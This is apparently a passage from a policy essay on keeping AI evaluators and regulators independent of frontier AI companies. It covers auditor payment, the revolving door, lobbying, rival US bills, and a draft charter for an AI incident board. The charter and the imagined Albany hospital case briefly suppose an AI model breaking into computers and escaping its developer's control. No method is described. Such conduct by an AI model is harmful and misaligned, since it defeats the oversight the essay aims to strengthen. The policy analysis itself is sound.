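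*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, has started doing this voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could see models that a company uses only internally, which release testing misses. But they could also start to think like the company's staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York keeps examiners inside large banks, and a review it commissioned in 2009 found that some deferred too much to the banks. Rotating evaluators every year or so would help, as would having the government pay them and decide what they publish.

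An engineer at an AI institute who hopes to join an AI company next year has a reason not to upset it. US law bars some senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they examined. A similar rule for AI would be reasonable, but a long ban covering the whole industry would drive away the people an institute most needs. Movement between regulators and industry isn't always corrupting. *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more staff left regulators for private jobs when enforcement was intense. Firms paying for expertise in strict rules would explain this better than firms rewarding leniency.

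*Payment.* AI companies choose the firms that do most outside testing today. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 proposed evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating and assigning them so that companies could not pick a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei’s new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A looser draft bill that Anthropic later circulated in Congress would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The main problem would remain, because an evaluator who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient this year.

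There is good experimental evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from companies. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors at random to a group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the true figure was 59%. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants then cut their pollution. The effect was large, but the experiment changed several things at once, and measuring pollution is easier than judging an AI model.

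Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a pooled fund run by an independent non-profit. Pooling would remove the direct financial link between a company and its evaluator, but the industry would still have collective influence because the companies could threaten to stop paying.

Companies can also shape an agency through lobbying before it exists. Anthropic's draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published ideas into legal language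 and did not include everything it wanted (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The company then said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Lawmakers need technical advice, and this kind of lobbying isn't proof of capture. The risk is that they have nobody but the lobbyists to ask. OpenAI's blueprint would have the US AI centre develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan warns that a body which keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". Public drafts, published comments and a log of meetings would let outsiders see what changed and who asked for the changes.

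### Independence or expertise?

Nearly every measure that protects an agency from capture by the industry it monitors also limits what the agency can learn. An institute that hired nobody from AI companies, accepted no help from them and kept its staff out of their offices would be independent, but it would probably miss most of what it needed to know.

It is better to make the government a good employer and accept some contact with industry. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* suggests a federally funded research centre, which a contractor runs for one government sponsor over many years. Such a centre can hire more flexibly than the civil service. It would be fairly independent of industry, but the sponsoring department would still control its contract.

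Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier companies, the government could assess them itself, perhaps faster than it could build a market of private auditors. That seems right for the most dangerous capabilities, where testers need classified knowledge anyway. Private auditors make more sense for routine checks, such as whether a company followed its own safety plan.

### The proposals in Washington

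The Obernolte–Trahan draft of June 2026 would override state laws and make developers with yearly revenue above $500 million publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also require audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan co-sponsored. It keeps the independent audits and incident reports and bases developers' duties on their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

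The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) responds to the problem that *Slaughter* created. It argues that if federal agencies can no longer be neutral, private auditors should do the technical work, while a federal clearinghouse accredits them, assigns them to companies and pays them from industry fees. This is close to the system that worked in Gujarat. But paying the fees is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide could stay out. A president who controlled the clearinghouse could also accredit friendly auditors, and the memo's safeguards would have to prevent that.

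Amodei's plan of November 2026 has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and pacing frontier AI development. It would let the government block risky training and have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the plan was received coolly outside Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill. Senate Democrats will therefore have much more say over which of these ideas reach a vote, though Trump could veto any bill that passes.

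| | Who would examine companies | State laws | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | Outside auditors, twice a year | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Could remove working state rules too soon |
| Evaluation clearinghouse | Accredited auditors, assigned centrally | No override among its main recommendations | Companies can opt out of the fees |
| Anthropic's and Amodei's plans | Independent and embedded evaluators | Override only if federal rules are at least as strict | The company's own draft bill was weaker |
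| OpenAI's blueprint | US AI centre before release, outside auditors yearly | Overrides state frontier safety laws | The centre can't block a release |

The override of state laws affects both safety and the durability of oversight. Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new standards. But Khan points out that if Congress overrides state laws before the federal system works, neither will operate for a while. And if a later president weakens the federal agency, no state office will be collecting reports. Congress could avoid both problems by delaying the override until GAO certifies that the federal agency is doing its job, and ending the override if the agency stops.

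### Do these rules protect the big companies?

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). In August he had objected to any AI regulator as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for their queues. He said models would wait for approval while China raced ahead (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026).

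The worry that audit requirements favor large firms is reasonable. If two audits a year cost a company $10 million, that would be 1.7% of revenue for a company with $600 million in revenue and under 0.02% for one with $60 billion. The $500 million threshold exempts small start-ups, but Khan calls such requirements a "tollbooth" that a growing company meets just as it tries to join the leaders. OpenAI's blueprint promises to avoid this problem but doesn't set the threshold or specify who pays.

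Charging companies in proportion to their revenue would mostly solve the cost problem. At 0.05%, the smaller company would pay $300,000 and the larger one $30 million, and the combined money would cover everyone's audits. The objection is also weaker against a waiting period for much stronger models, which would restrict the leading companies first and give their competitors time to catch up, than against a licence that depended on expensive safety records, which would favour the leading companies.

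### A charter for an AI incident board

Here is a short charter for an American board that would investigate cases like the imagined break-in at the hospital in Albany.

1. The board investigates incidents in which an AI system kills or injures someone, breaks into a computer or escapes its developer's control, and near misses of the same kinds. It does not judge whether what a system says is true or fair.
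2. It belongs to the legislative branch and cannot write rules, impose fines or sue.
3. The four party leaders in Congress each name one member for a single six-year term. Those four choose a chair, and if they can't agree in 90 days, the head of GAO chooses. Removing a member takes two-thirds of both houses.
4. Any two members can open a case.
5. Companies must preserve their records of an incident and give the board access to them, and to the model, within ten days. If a company refuses, the Commerce Department or a state attorney general can take it to court.
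6. Staff publish the facts after 60 days and a full report after a year. Four members can together delay either one by up to 90 days, once, and must publish their reasons. Details that would help attackers go in a confidential annex.
7. Congress provides $300 million for five years at a time and recovers it through a charge on large developers' revenue, which goes to the Treasury.
8. Staff may not investigate a company that employed them in the past two years, or join one they investigated until a year after leaving.
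9. GAO audits the board every two years, including the cases it did not open.
10. An outside panel reviews the board every seven years. The board continues unless Congress passes a law to end it.

**A hostile president** could not dismiss the board's members or move their staff. Belonging to the legislative branch doesn't fully protect officials, since Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress in 2025, but the president appoints the librarian and would not appoint these members. The president could tell the National Security Agency to withhold evidence and the Commerce Department not to enforce clause 5. In the Albany case, New York's attorney general could still go to court for the logs. The company, with the administration's support, would probably argue that demanding records is an executive power. If the company won, the board would have to rely on evidence provided voluntarily and would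 learn much less.

An appropriation for fiscal years 2028 to 2032 would last through all but the final four months of the next presidential term. If the funding instead ran out in a hostile president's first year, that president would have an early chance to veto its renewal.

**A hostile legislature** is the threat this charter protects against least. Placing the board under Congress makes it easier for Congress to harm the board, and a majority could, with the president's agreement, cancel its five-year funding, as Congress did for public broadcasting. A friendly president could veto a repeal but could not appropriate new money. The charter would mainly delay a shutdown, because opponents would have to pass a law. In the meantime, the board could keep publishing, and hospitals, insurers and power companies that used its reports could lobby for it. The board should therefore aim to publish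 something useful to them in its first year.

A government that favours an AI company might want the Albany report to blame the hospital's software instead of the company. It could get three votes for that conclusion if the chair went along. But it could not easily hide how the model escaped, because the staff would already have published the facts and the other two members could write a dissent. Members serve single terms, so none of them needs to please anyone to be reappointed. If the board tried to avoid the case, two members could open it, and GAO would later ask about any case the board had not opened.

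Party balance would fail if both parties wanted the same answer, for instance because they feared that blaming the company would help China. All five members might then approve a conclusion that was too lenient toward the company. Readers would still have the staff's account of the facts, and perhaps a separate investigation by New York, if Congress had left the state that power.
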